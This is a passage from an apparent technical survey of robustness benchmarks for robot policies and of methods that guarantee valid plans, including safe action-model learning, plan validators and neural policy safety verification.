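OpenVLA-OFT and Leap-VLA have almost the same total but different strengths, so the better choice depends on the deployment. The published totals reflect the benchmark's mix of changes, which few deployments will share, but the success rates for each type of change can be reweighted to match a deployment, just as they can for size. If half of a deployment's tasks involve a new camera position and the other half a new starting pose, the expected success rate is 44% for OpenVLA-OFT and 73% for Leap-VLA. If the two changes are lighting and background instead, the rates are 91% and 55%.

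The standard test is also a poor guide to which model will do better in altered scenes. NF-VLA scored higher than ABot-M0 on standard LIBERO (98.4% against 96.8%) but lower on the altered tasks (72.6% against 80.0%).

The size of a change matters as well as its kind. Fei and colleagues sorted their tasks into five difficulty levels by how well four existing models did on them. Leap-VLA's success rate fell from 80.4% at the easiest level to 53.3% at the hardest. A developer therefore needs to know how large the changes in a deployment will be before using any of these figures to predict success.

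Training on altered scenes helps with some changes much more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 examples with changes of these kinds. Success with new camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success with new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. After such training, the benchmark tests new examples of kinds of change the model has already seen, which is closer to interpolation. Its results are then weaker evidence of how the model would handle kinds of change that are in neither the training nor the test.

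Success rates can also miss changes in behaviour. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports that altered inputs can change how a robot moves even when it reaches the goal. This matters if the robot has to avoid people or fragile objects, because a run with an unusual route can still count as a success.

### Changed effects of actions

Changes in physics and hardware are the closest robotics equivalent to a planning domain with altered action effects, because the same command produces a different result. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) introduces 11 kinds of change to the robot's setup, including how far the arm moves in response to a command, how often the policy can send commands, and how the camera and arm are aligned. Each has five levels, from everyday drift to a markedly different setup. Earlier robustness benchmarks based on LIBERO omitted most of these changes.

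*RoboAda* (2026) changes the physics without changing how the scene looks. The tests include delayed commands, an extra load of 35 newtons (the weight of about 3.6 kg), worn joints with more friction, and stiffness reduced to 15% of its normal value. These changes don't appear in a camera image taken before the robot moves, so the policy can detect them only through their effects on its movements.

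An early trial for this study shows how easily such a test can be too weak. Making the objects 20 times heavier and reducing friction to a tenth did not change the policy's success rate, but the simulated objects were extremely light to begin with. The study later made them 100 times heavier, which gave the median object a mass of 2.3 kg. Its original mass was therefore about 23 grams, and 20 times that is less than half a kilogram. To interpret an unchanged score, testers need to know whether the change was large enough to matter physically, not just the size of the multiplier.

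*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) changes the setup in the middle of a task. Once the gripper comes within 18 cm of a chosen object, one of eight events happens, such as the target moving, an obstacle appearing or the camera shifting. A policy that memorised a movement cannot respond, and neither can a program that makes a complete plan at the start and takes no further observations. Responding to such changes is a separate ability from handling more objects, since even a one-object task can change halfway through.

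A real deployment often differs from the test in several of these ways at once. If OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97% of ordinary runs, 60% with a new camera position and 37% with a new starting pose, a simple estimate for both changes together is 0.60 · 0.37 / 0.97, or 23%. This assumes that each change reduces the success rate by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on this model, with 2,000 runs for each condition, and found that success was consistently lower than this kind of estimate from separate tests.

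## Learning methods and plan checkers that guarantee valid plans

A test score predicts performance only in deployments that resemble the test. Two methods can guarantee that a plan is valid without relying on a score, though neither guarantees that the system will find a plan. The first learns an action model conservative enough that every plan made with it also works in the true domain, and the second checks each plan before the system executes it.

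### Learning only what the observations prove

In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) studied situations in which a failed action is unacceptable. They give the example of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body and can't make a new plan if the first one fails. A learner can't experiment in such a setting, so it has to rely on records of successful actions, with the complete state before and after each one.

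The learner starts with every possible precondition, including contradictory ones, so it initially rules out every action. Each observation then removes the preconditions that didn't hold. If s is the state before an action and s′ the state after it, the rule is

learned preconditions = ⋂ s and learned effects = ⋃ (s′ ∖ s),

taken over all observations of the action. The states here also list which facts are false. A precondition therefore survives only if it held every time, and an effect is anything that changed at least once.

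Suppose a truck can drive between locations A, B and C, and there is one package. The learner observes the truck driving from A to B three times, with the package in a different place each time.

| Observation | Where the package is | Learned preconditions about the package |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At B | At B, not at A, not at C, not in the truck |
| 2 | At C | Not at A, not in the truck |
| 3 | In the truck | Not at A |

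The learned preconditions also require the truck to be at A and not at B or C. The learned effects are that the truck is at B and no longer at A. In reality, the truck only has to be at A, but the conditions about B and C are harmless because it can't be in two places at once. However, the learned model also requires that the package not be at A when the truck leaves A for B, although nothing would go wrong if it were. A fourth observation with the package at A would remove this requirement.

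This grounded version has to learn every trip separately. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) extends the rule to lifted models. For an action drive(t, x, y), its algorithm, SAM, considers only facts about the truck t and the locations x and y. It ignores the package, so any one of the three observations is enough to learn how every truck drives between any two locations. This works only if the action's parameters include every object that matters. If trucks could drive only with a package on board, SAM could not learn that requirement from drive(t, x, y).

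### Why every plan is valid

Stern and Juba proved that any plan that is valid in the learned model is also valid in the true one. Juba and colleagues proved the same for lifted models. The argument has three steps:

1. A true precondition held before every successful action, so the rule never removes it. Whenever the learned model allows an action, the true model does too.
2. Every learned effect is a change that really happened, so the learned model contains no false effects.
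3. The learned model can lack a true effect only if the fact already had its final value before every observed use of the action. That value is then a learned precondition, so it already holds whenever the learned model allows the action.

For example, suppose driving also locks the truck's doors, but the doors were already locked before every observed trip. The learned model doesn't list locking as an effect, but it requires the doors to be locked before a trip, so it still predicts the right state afterwards.

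Both models therefore predict the same state after every action that the learned model allows, so errors can't build up over a long plan. Applying this to each action in turn shows that the whole plan works and reaches the goal. For lifted models, this holds for any number of objects.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The learner sees every fact before and after each action, without errors.
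- An action always has the same effects.
- The preconditions are a list of facts that must all be true or false, with no alternatives such as "A or B".
- The effects don't depend on other conditions.
- In the lifted version, an action's parameters always stand for different objects.

Juba and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable in video games and other digital environments, and in places with reliable sensors, such as warehouses designed for robots.

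The last assumption prevents ambiguity. For example, if A is red after paint(A, A), then paint(x, y) could colour x, y or both. An extended version of SAM drops the assumption and allows the action only where every remaining explanation predicts the same result, such as when x and y are again the same object. This version may need exponentially many variants of an action to cover these cases.

Errors in the observations are a more serious problem. Suppose that on a fourth trip, with the package in the truck, a camera wrongly records that the truck started at C. The rule then removes "truck at A" from the preconditions. This single error makes the model unsafe, because it now allows the truck to drive from A to B when the truck is at C.

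Failed attempts can expose such errors. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, keep track of all the models that fit the observations, including failures. In the example, the only preconditions left after the misreading are that the truck isn't at B and the package isn't at A. Both hold when the truck is at C and the package is at B, so if the action is recorded as failing in that state, no model fits all the records. The failed attempt lets the algorithm detect the problem, which it would otherwise miss, and report that either the data contain errors or the domain breaks the assumptions.

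Juba and colleagues expect that learning could tolerate random errors if all facts had the same error rate or the rates were known, though the guarantee would then hold only with high probability. They think safe learning is probably impossible if the environment is also random and the error rates are unknown and vary between facts.

Other work extends safe learning to numbers, random effects and conditional effects. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) points out that Conditional-SAM, a 2024 method for conditional effects, has to consider exponentially many hypotheses. The newer method tracks how likely different conditions are and examines only the most promising ones. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) also uses probabilities, to learn when some facts are hidden. Such methods can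 use more realistic data, but a probable model doesn't give the certainty that SAM does under its stricter assumptions.

### How many observations are enough

A model that allows no actions is perfectly safe and useless. Stern and Juba therefore also calculated how much data the learner needs to solve most problems. They assume that the observed problems and the future ones come from the same probability distribution, which can be any distribution, and that each observed problem comes with a successful action sequence. It's enough to observe

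m ≥ (2 ln d) · |A| / ε · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

sequences, where |A| is the number of grounded actions, |X| is the number of variables that describe a state, and d is the largest number of values a variable can have. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model can then solve all but a share ε of the solvable problems from that distribution.

Blocksworld with eight blocks has 128 grounded actions and 81 true-or-false facts. For ε = δ = 5%, the formula gives about 331,000 sequences for eight blocks and 5.4 million for 17.

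The lifted bound doesn't depend on the number of objects. For each action, count the facts that predicates can form from the action's own parameters, and let K be the total over all actions. The bound of Juba and colleagues is then

m ≥ (2K ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

In Blocksworld, pick-up(x) and put-down(x) each have five such facts: clear(x), ontable(x), holding(x), on(x, x) and handempty. The actions stack(x, y) and unstack(x, y) have two parameters, so they have eleven each. K is therefore 32, and 1,467 sequences are enough for any number of blocks.

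The logarithm of 3 appears because an action model can require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or not mention it. Effects have the same three options, so there are 3²ᴷ possible models. Suppose one of them would rule out a necessary step in more than a share ε of the sequences. The chance that m observed sequences include no such step is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The bound makes m large enough that this is unlikely for even one of the 3²ᴷ models.

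In practice, SAM needs far less data. Juba and colleagues tested it in 12 domains from the planning competitions, stopping once the learned model was equivalent to the true one. One action sequence was enough in 11 domains, and Parking, which involves rearranging cars along kerbs, took two. The table compares the number of observed actions for SAM and FAMA, a learner that finds a model consistent with the data but doesn't guarantee safety.

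| Problem | SAM | FAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 7 blocks | 13 | 22 |
| Blocksworld, 14 blocks | 42 | 72 |
| Floortile, 5 × 4 tiles and 2 robots | 16 | 52 |
| Parking, 8 kerbs and 14 cars | 72 | 98 |
| Sliding-tile puzzle, 24 tiles | 1 | 1 |

These figures are minimums because they assume that someone stops the learner at exactly the right moment, which requires knowing the true model. In a real application, SAM's output doesn't show whether all the remaining preconditions are necessary. If learning stops too early, the plans are still valid, but some solvable problems are left without one.

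### What a safe model rules out

The guarantee that plans are valid holds wherever the problems come from, as long as the actions still work the same way. But the bound on the share of problems solved applies only to problems from the same distribution as the observations.

Suppose all the observed Blocksworld problems involve towers of at most two blocks. Every observed stack(x, y) then puts x on a block that is on the table, so SAM keeps ontable(y) as a precondition. A planner using the learned model can solve problems with 500 blocks if the goal has only two-block towers, but it can't solve any problem that requires building a three-block tower, even if there are only three blocks. Coverage could therefore fall from 100% to zero, but the planner would never return an invalid plan.

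A less cautious rule wouldn't solve this without giving up the guarantee, because the observations are equally consistent with a domain in which blocks can be stacked only on blocks that are on the table. Juba and colleagues prove that the grounded rule gives the least restrictive model that is certain to be safe given the observations, and that the lifted versions share this property.

Aineto and Scala also build an optimistic model, which allows every action that could still be possible given the observations. A system can use it alongside the safe model. If a plan exists under the safe model, the system can execute it. If no plan exists under the optimistic model, the problem is unsolvable. If a plan exists only under the optimistic model, it may fail, and the system needs more observations.

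They compared the two models in four planning domains, after adding irrelevant parameters to the actions to make learning harder. The score combined how often a model wrongly allowed an action and how often it wrongly ruled one out. A safe model never wrongly allows an action, so its score depends only on how often it wrongly rules one out. The optimistic model usually did better after only a few observations, and the safe model often overtook it later. The safe model did particularly well in Blocksworld, where the data contained 882 failed attempts and 66 successful actions. When strict preconditions make most attempts fail, a cautious model is close to correct. The optimistic model did well in Satellite, which had 166 failures and 64 successes.

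### Checking each plan before execution

If the true action model is available, a system can check a plan without any information about how the planner works. VAL, the validator used in many of the earlier experiments, does this by executing the plan on the model, checking each action's preconditions and finally the goal. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) report in *VAL* that they first developed it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. If a plan is invalid, VAL also outputs suggested repairs.

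VAL can also check plans in which quantities such as a battery's charge change continuously. It must check that a condition holds throughout an action, not only at the start and end. Howey and colleagues give the example t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. VAL has to find where the expression crosses zero, so it supports only certain kinds of functions.

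For ordinary STRIPS plans, the work of checking a plan is proportional to its length. A Blocksworld action has at most eight preconditions and effects in total, so the 1,194-action plan that LAMA found in the tests of language models takes at most 9,552 simple operations to check, plus one for each fact in the goal. Finding a plan can be much harder, although it is easy in Blocksworld. Planning is PSPACE-complete in general, and no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

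When a plan checker rejects every invalid plan before execution, the planner's errors affect only how many problems the system solves. The planner can therefore be a neural policy, a language model or any other program. The system can also generate several plans and execute the first one that passes. A transformer trained to verify plans can't provide the same guarantee, because it sometimes accepts an invalid plan.

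A policy that chooses one action at a time doesn't produce a complete plan in advance. If the domain is deterministic, the system can generate a plan by running the policy on the action model, then check it before acting. If something unexpected happens during execution, the system can check the remaining actions again from the new state.

### Validators with a correctness proof

Validators can have bugs too. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that VAL accepted some faulty plans and crashed on some correct ones. INVAL, a validator written to follow the definition of PDDL more closely, never finished checking some correct plans. INVAL was also much slower than VAL, whose optimisations make its code harder to compare with the definition.

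Abdulaziz and Lammich avoided this trade-off with Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing mathematical definitions and proofs, in which a small core checks every proof step. They first defined what a valid plan is, without regard to speed. The definition takes 50 lines. The corresponding code takes 163 lines in INVAL and 224 in VAL, although these programs support somewhat different features. They then wrote a faster version with efficient data structures and proved that it always gives the same answer as the definition. Isabelle translated this version into an executable program, which was about as fast as VAL.

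The proof doesn't show that the definition is right. For example, the definition applies deletions before additions, but some users may assume the opposite order. Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore also proved that it has some properties a sensible definition should have, such as preventing plans from producing facts with undeclared predicates. They left out one feature of PDDL's type system because its meaning is unclear and existing validators interpret it differently. Users also have to trust Isabelle's core, its translation into executable code and the compiler.

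The original validator doesn't cover actions with durations, but *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) adds a verified validator that does. In *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (2020), Abdulaziz and Lammich published their definitions and proofs, along with a verified checker for the problem format that the Fast Downward planner uses.

A plan validator can't check a claim that no plan exists. Abdulaziz and Kurz, in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, found that a leading planner sometimes wrongly reported that a problem had no plan of a certain length. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses claims of unsolvability for problems with timed actions. A validator also can't show that a planner will succeed on the next problem, because showing that requires a proof about the whole planning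 program.

### Checking a plan against a learned model

A validator can accept a plan that doesn't work if its action model is wrong. Suppose a learned Blocksworld model lacks the precondition clear(y) for stack(x, y), and block C is on block B. The plan pick-up(A), stack(A, B) is valid in this model but fails when executed, because C is in the way. A formally verified validator would accept it too, since its proof covers only whether the plan follows the given model.

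The check is especially weak if the planner used the same learned model. A correct planner returns only plans that are valid in its model, so checking them against that model can reveal only bugs in the planner. For example, the faulty plans that Núñez-Molina and colleagues got from their extracted Logistics models should all have passed such a check.

Agreement with the training data isn't enough either. Juba and colleagues give the example of a model with the right effects and no preconditions. It is consistent with any successful action, and a validator using it would accept any action sequence that reaches the goal in the model.

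If SAM's assumptions hold, any plan that is valid in a model it learns is also valid in the true domain. A developer without a hand-written model could therefore have a language model propose plans and check them against the SAM model. The check would reject some plans that work, but every plan that passed would work.

A system also needs a safe fallback when a plan fails the check. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) describes a planner that applies safety limits inside a neural model of two continuous control tasks. Between a fifth and a quarter of test runs still ended in a violation. Most violations followed plans that the learned model had already flagged as unsafe, but the system had no fallback.

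## Verifying a neural policy for one problem size

A plan checker tests one plan at a time, so it can reject a poor policy's plans and leave a system with nothing to execute. Researchers can also verify the policy itself before deployment, by proving that it never reaches an unsafe state from any state in a given set of start states. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) presents a method for doing this in planning domains. The method needs a formal model of the domain, the trained network, and conditions that describe the start states and the unsafe states. Actions can have several possible outcomes, and the proof has to cover all of them.

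The simplest approach would be to run the policy from every start state and list every state it can reach. This would be easy in standard Blocksworld with eight blocks, which has only 695,417 states. The version that Vinzent and colleagues used has many more, because a move can fail and each block has a counter that goes up when moving it fails. If each counter had just four possible values, the eight counters would multiply the number of states by 4⁸, to about 46 billion.

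### Grouping states by conditions

Predicate abstraction sorts states into groups instead of listing them one by one. The user chooses a few true-or-false conditions, and states that satisfy the same conditions belong to the same group.

Suppose a truck carries packages from a depot across a bridge to a shop. Its position x is 0 at the depot, 1 on the bridge and 2 at the shop, and it holds b packages, from 0 to 3. The bridge can't bear three packages, so x = 1 with b = 3 is unsafe. The truck starts empty at the depot. It can load a package there if it has room, or drive one place forward. A tiny network gives each action a score,

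load score = max(0, 4 − 2b) and drive score = b,

and the policy takes the action with the higher score. The function max(0, ·) is called a ReLU, and the neurons in the hidden layers of the real networks apply it to weighted sums of their inputs.

The conditions x ≥ 1 and b ≥ 3 sort the twelve states into four groups. The method adds a transition from one group to another if at least one state in the first group makes the network choose an action that leads to the second. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, answers this question for each pair of groups. For example, loading leads from "at the depot with at most two packages" to "at the depot with three" only if some whole number b satisfies

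0 ≤ b ≤ 2, b + 1 ≥ 3 and max(0, 4 − 2b) > b.

The first two constraints leave only b = 2. The load score is then 0 and the drive score is 2, so the network selects drive and the transition doesn't exist. The table shows every transition the search has to consider.

| From | Action | To | Does a suitable state exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, 0–2 packages | Load | Depot, 0–2 packages | Yes, b = 0 |
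| Depot, 0–2 packages | Load | Depot, 3 packages | No |
| Depot, 0–2 packages | Drive | Past the depot, 0–2 packages | Yes, b = 2 |
| Depot, 0–2 packages | Drive | Past the depot, 3 packages | No |
| Past the depot, 0–2 packages | Drive | Past the depot, 0–2 packages | Yes, x = 1 and b = 2 |
| Past the depot, 0–2 packages | Drive | Past the depot, 3 packages | No |

The search never reaches the group that contains the unsafe state, so the policy is safe. Every real step of the policy corresponds to a transition between groups, so a real run to an unsafe state would appear as a path in the graph. The domain itself allows an accident, since only the network's choices prevent the truck from loading a third package.

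### Solving the constraints for a real network

In a real network, each ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes on its input, so the solver has to consider two cases per neuron. Two hidden layers of 64 neurons each have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases. Solvers can rule out most of them early, but Z3, a general-purpose solver, was still too slow for all but a few of the tests.

Vinzent and colleagues therefore used Marabou, a solver designed for ReLU networks. Marabou treats whole-number variables as real numbers, so it can accept constraints that no whole numbers satisfy. If no real numbers satisfy the constraints, no whole numbers do either, and the transition doesn't exist. If Marabou finds a fractional solution such as b = 1.2, the program runs Marabou again, once with b ≤ 1 and once with b ≥ 2. It continues until it finds a whole-number solution or has ruled out every branch. This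 method is exact, and it took only slightly longer than accepting fractional solutions.

### False alarms and automatic refinement

A path to an unsafe group doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe, because the path may be spurious. In a spurious path, one step reaches one state in a group and the next step starts from a different state in that group, although no real run connects them.

Suppose a second network loads when the truck is empty and drives when it has one package, but would load again if it had two. The truck never has two packages at the depot, so this policy is also safe. But the first group still includes the state with b = 2, so the graph now contains a path that loads once, reaches the group with three packages and drives onto the bridge. Taking these two actions from the real start puts only one package on the bridge.

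In the 2022 study, people chose the conditions by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated this step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their program starts with no conditions, looks for a path to an unsafe state and checks whether the path is real. If it isn't, the program adds conditions that exclude the path and searches again.

In the example, the program works backwards from the accident. The truck has three packages on the bridge, so it must have had three before driving and two before loading. This gives the new condition b ≥ 2, which separates the state with two packages from those with none or one. The network never loads when the truck has one package, so there is no transition between the new groups, and the next search proves that the policy is safe.

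A path can also be spurious because of the network alone. Suppose the network also reads a fuel gauge that goes from 0 to 5, and has the truck load a second package if the gauge shows 2 or less. The truck always starts with 5. If no condition mentions fuel, the graph contains a path with three loading actions followed by driving. The domain allows this sequence, but the real truck has a full tank and leaves after the first package. The program compares the real state with the state the solver used to justify the second loading action. If the gauge showed 2 in the solver's state, the program adds the condition "fuel > 2".

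Vinzent and colleagues prove that refinement always ends with either a safety proof or a real unsafe run. Each round separates at least two states that were in the same group, and the number of states is finite. Refinement could still take far too many rounds in practice.

### Running times and other methods

The 2023 tests used networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. A state is unsafe in Blocksworld if too many blocks are on the table, in the 8-puzzle if certain tiles are in certain positions, and in Transport if an overloaded truck is on a bridge. Only some of the networks take the counters for failed moves as input. Each run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

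| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, counters ignored | Safe, 9 s | Safe, 13 s | Safe, 82 s |
| 6 blocks, counters ignored | Safe, 4 min | Safe, 5 min | Safe, 1.6 h |
| 8 blocks, counters ignored | Safe, 8.1 h | No result | No result |
| 4 blocks, counters read | Safe, 6 min | Safe, 10 min | Safe, 7.0 h |
| 6 blocks, counters read | Safe, 40 min | Safe, 22 min | No result |
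| 8 blocks, counters read | Unsafe, 3 min | No result | No result |
| 8-puzzle, counters ignored | Unsafe, 5 min | Safe, 11.1 h | Safe, 11.7 h |
| 8-puzzle, counters read | Unsafe, 2.2 h | No result | No result |
| Transport | Unsafe, 1 s | Unsafe, 1 min | Unsafe, 1 s |

For the smallest networks in the first three rows, going from four blocks to six multiplied the running time by 30, and going from six to eight multiplied it by 114. If two more blocks multiplied it by 114 again, ten blocks would take more than five weeks. Verification often finished sooner for the unsafe policies because their failures took only one to four steps.

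The number of conditions also matters, because very few make the groups large and each solver query hard, while too many produce too many groups. In the 2022 tests, the best hand-made sets for Blocksworld described the positions of the blocks exactly and left out the counters. If a policy ignores the counters, someone who noticed this could probably delete them from the model and list the remaining states directly. The automatic method is most useful when nobody knows in advance which variables matter, or when the network reads all of them.

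Other methods did worse at proving safety. In 2022, listing the reachable states took less than a second in Racetrack, a small driving game, but ran out of memory in every other domain. Bounded model checking, which uses the solver to check whole runs of a fixed length and needs a copy of the network for every step, found short failures but never got beyond five steps with eight blocks. In 2023, the general verification tool nuXmv proved no policies safe, though it found all six unsafe ones. It was about 10 to 22 times faster than the new method on three of the unsafe policies and 11 to 189 times slower on the Transport ones.

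Changing the type of policy may speed up verification more than using a faster solver. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues trained sums of decision trees to imitate neural policies. The tree policies performed about as well as the neural ones on these benchmarks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. Each branch in a tree compares one variable with a constant, which is much easier to analyse than layers of weighted sums.

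### Safe policies that never reach the goal

A policy that does nothing is safe if its start states are safe. In the early proofs, a network could choose an inapplicable action, which ended the run, so a policy might count as safe only because it had stalled.

Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, extended the method to policies that choose only among applicable actions. One 8-puzzle policy that had counted as safe was unsafe under this rule. Checking which actions are applicable makes the solver's task harder, and for six blocks and 16 neurons per layer, the running time rose from 98 seconds to 6.3 hours. The new version also stops each run at the goal, so it ignores accidents that could happen only afterwards. It still doesn't prove that the policy reaches the goal, so a policy that drives a truck back and forth forever would pass.

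### Bounds on the probability of failure

These proofs ignore how likely each outcome is, so a policy counts as unsafe even if only one extremely unlikely run reaches an unsafe state. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, instead gave each outcome a probability. Their program calculates lower and upper bounds on the chance that the policy ever reaches an unsafe state from the worst start state.

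One path is usually not enough to refute a claim that the chance of failure is at most 40%. The program therefore collects paths until their probabilities add up to more than 40%, for example 20%, 15% and 10%. It also checks that all the paths can begin in the same start state. If the third path requires a different start state, the first two add up to only 35%, which doesn't refute the claim. The program then adds conditions that separate the start states.

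The analysis finished for 16 of 32 combinations of problem and policy. For four blocks and 64 neurons per layer, it took 2.1 hours to show that the chance of failure was between 17% and 19%. For one policy with six blocks and 32 neurons, the range was 27% to 30% after four hours. In ten of the unfinished cases, the range was still 10% to 100%. The researchers had changed the domains since the earlier safety proofs, for example by letting blocks fall onto the table at random, so these high failure rates don't contradict those proofs. Five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers together finished only one of the 32 cases.

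Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed a different source of chance, the policy's own random choice of actions with learned probabilities. Their method divides the states into regions and bounds the probability of each action in each region. It uses these bounds to limit the chance of failure within a fixed number of steps. The method suits problems with continuous variables such as speed.

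### Checks that need less information

If no model of the environment is available, a developer can still check single decisions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should never choose to move forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensor readings are slightly wrong. Exact solvers can check whether a policy meets this requirement, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size.

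Bounding the network's outputs is faster but less precise. In the first truck example, if b is between 0 and 1, the load score is between 2 and 4 and the drive score is between 0 and 1, so the network always loads. If b is between 1 and 2, the ranges are 0 to 2 and 1 to 2, which overlap, so the calculation doesn't show which action the network chooses. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called ProVe that splits the input range into smaller pieces until the output ranges no longer overlap, and reports what share of the inputs leads to a forbidden choice. None of these checks can detect an accident that results from several individually reasonable decisions.

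Developers who have a model of the environment but no access to the network's weights can use statistical model checking, which is essentially random testing. It runs the policy many times in the model and estimates the chance of failure with a margin of error.

### Comparing a proof with a random test

The proof for eight blocks and 16 neurons per layer took 8.1 hours. If one simulated run took a hundredth of a second, a tester could do 2.9 million runs in that time. If none of them failed, the tester could put an upper limit of about one in a million on the failure rate. That would be enough for many purposes, and such testing would also be possible with much larger networks.

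But the random test could easily miss rare combinations of events. Suppose the policy reaches an unsafe state only if five particular moves fail in succession, and each fails 1% of the time. The test would then reach that state about once in ten billion runs. The result also depends on the failure rates the tester chooses. A safety proof covers every combination of failed moves, regardless of how likely each one is.

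Researchers sometimes build the model for such a proof from recorded runs instead of writing it by hand. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* that gaps in the recordings limit what model checking can guarantee, so they combine it with a targeted search for failures.

The method also requires networks that are tiny by current standards. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it isn't clear how to verify large language models at all. The method can't handle the graph networks that solve problems with hundreds of blocks either, and in 2023 Vinzent and colleagues called supporting them a major next step.

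A proof for eight blocks gives no guarantee for nine. The verified networks have one input for each state variable, so the eight-block network can't take a nine-block problem as input. A graph network could, but it would need a new proof for each number of blocks, and the running times above suggest that these proofs would become impractical at around ten blocks. Covering every size requires a proof about the rules a program follows, rather than about a finite set of states.

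## Proving a planning program correct for every problem size

A proof can cover infinitely many instances if a few actions reduce each large instance to a slightly smaller one. Suppose the hand is empty and the goal is to have nothing on top of block A. Cui, Kuang and Liu (2022), in *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, give a program for this task: while something is on A, pick up the top block of the tower above A and put it on the table.

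Let n be the number of blocks above A. We claim that the program clears A in 2n actions and leaves the hand empty.

- **No blocks above A.** A is already clear, so the program does nothing, which takes 2 · 0 actions.
- **From n blocks to n + 1.** Assume that the claim is true for n blocks. With n + 1 blocks, the top block x is clear and rests on some block y, so unstack(x, y) is applicable. The hand then holds x, so put-down(x) is applicable too. After these two actions, the hand is empty and n blocks remain above A. By assumption, the program finishes in 2n more actions, which makes 2(n + 1) in total.

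The proof uses induction. The first case proves the claim for zero blocks, and the second extends it from zero blocks to one, from one to two, and so on to any height.

The proof also relies on domain constraints, so the theorem has to state them. If the hand held a block, the first unstack action would be inapplicable. If the state contained both on(A, B) and on(B, A), there would be no top block to pick up.

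### Hand proofs for learned policies

Learned policies often allow several actions in the same state, so a proof has to cover every allowed action. Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, learned policies from one to three small instances per domain and proved most of the policies correct by hand.

These policies consist of rules about features, which are quantities that a program can calculate in any instance. For the task of clearing a block x, the main features are n, the number of blocks above x, and H, which is 1 if the hand holds a block and 0 otherwise. The policy picks up a block above x if the hand is empty, and otherwise puts the held block down anywhere except above x. One training instance with five blocks was enough to learn this policy.

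The proof shows that the policy always allows some action until it reaches the goal, and that every allowed action reduces the pair (n, H). Pairs are compared by n first, and by H only if n is equal. With two blocks above x, the pair goes from (2, 0) to (1, 1), (1, 0) and then (0, 1), at which point x is clear. Picking up a block raises H, but the pair still gets smaller because n falls. Since every action reduces the pair, the policy can never return to an earlier state. Each instance has finitely many states, so the policy must eventually stop, and it can stop only at the goal.

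Francès and colleagues used the same argument for Blocksworld instances whose goals fix the position of every block. They call a block well placed if it and all the blocks below it are in their final positions. The policy moves misplaced blocks to the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. Each move reduces the number of blocks that aren't well placed or, if that number stays the same, the number of blocks that aren't on the table.

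This argument works only if the goal remains reachable from every state. In Spanner, a man collects spanners along a one-way path to tighten nuts at the end, and he can't go back for one he has missed. Francès and colleagues therefore offered only an informal argument for their Spanner policy. Bonet and Geffner (2025) give the general condition in *Learning General Policies From Examples*: a policy solves a set of instances exactly when it always has a next action before the goal, never reaches a dead end and never runs forever.

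Sometimes we can prove from the rules alone that a policy can't run forever. In the policy for clearing a block, no rule increases n, so the policy can pick up a block only finitely many times. It can put down a block only after picking one up, so it must eventually stop. If the second rule allowed n to change, the policy could pick up the same block and put it back forever. Bonet and Geffner build this kind of test into their learning method.

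### Automatic proofs for simplified problems

Proofs written by hand take experts' time and may contain unnoticed mistakes. Early automatic methods applied only to restricted classes of problems. In 2010, Hu and Levesque studied "one-dimensional" problems, in which essentially one quantity can grow without limit, and showed that logical reasoning can find provably correct general plans for them.

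Another approach replaces the original problem with a simpler one, called an abstraction. To clear block A, Cui and colleagues keep only n, the number of blocks above A, and H, whether a block is being held. They define two abstract actions. One picks up a block if H is false and n is above zero, which makes H true and lowers n. The other puts the block aside, which makes H false. Alternating these actions until n is zero solves the abstract problem for a tower of any height.

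The solution carries over to the real problem if the abstraction is sound. Roughly, the real actions must be able to carry out each abstract action with its specified effects, and reaching the abstract goal must guarantee reaching the real one. The researchers checked such conditions by translating them into logical formulas for the solver Z3. Z3 can't directly count the blocks above A, so they had it prove that exactly one block stops being above A and no new block is put there.

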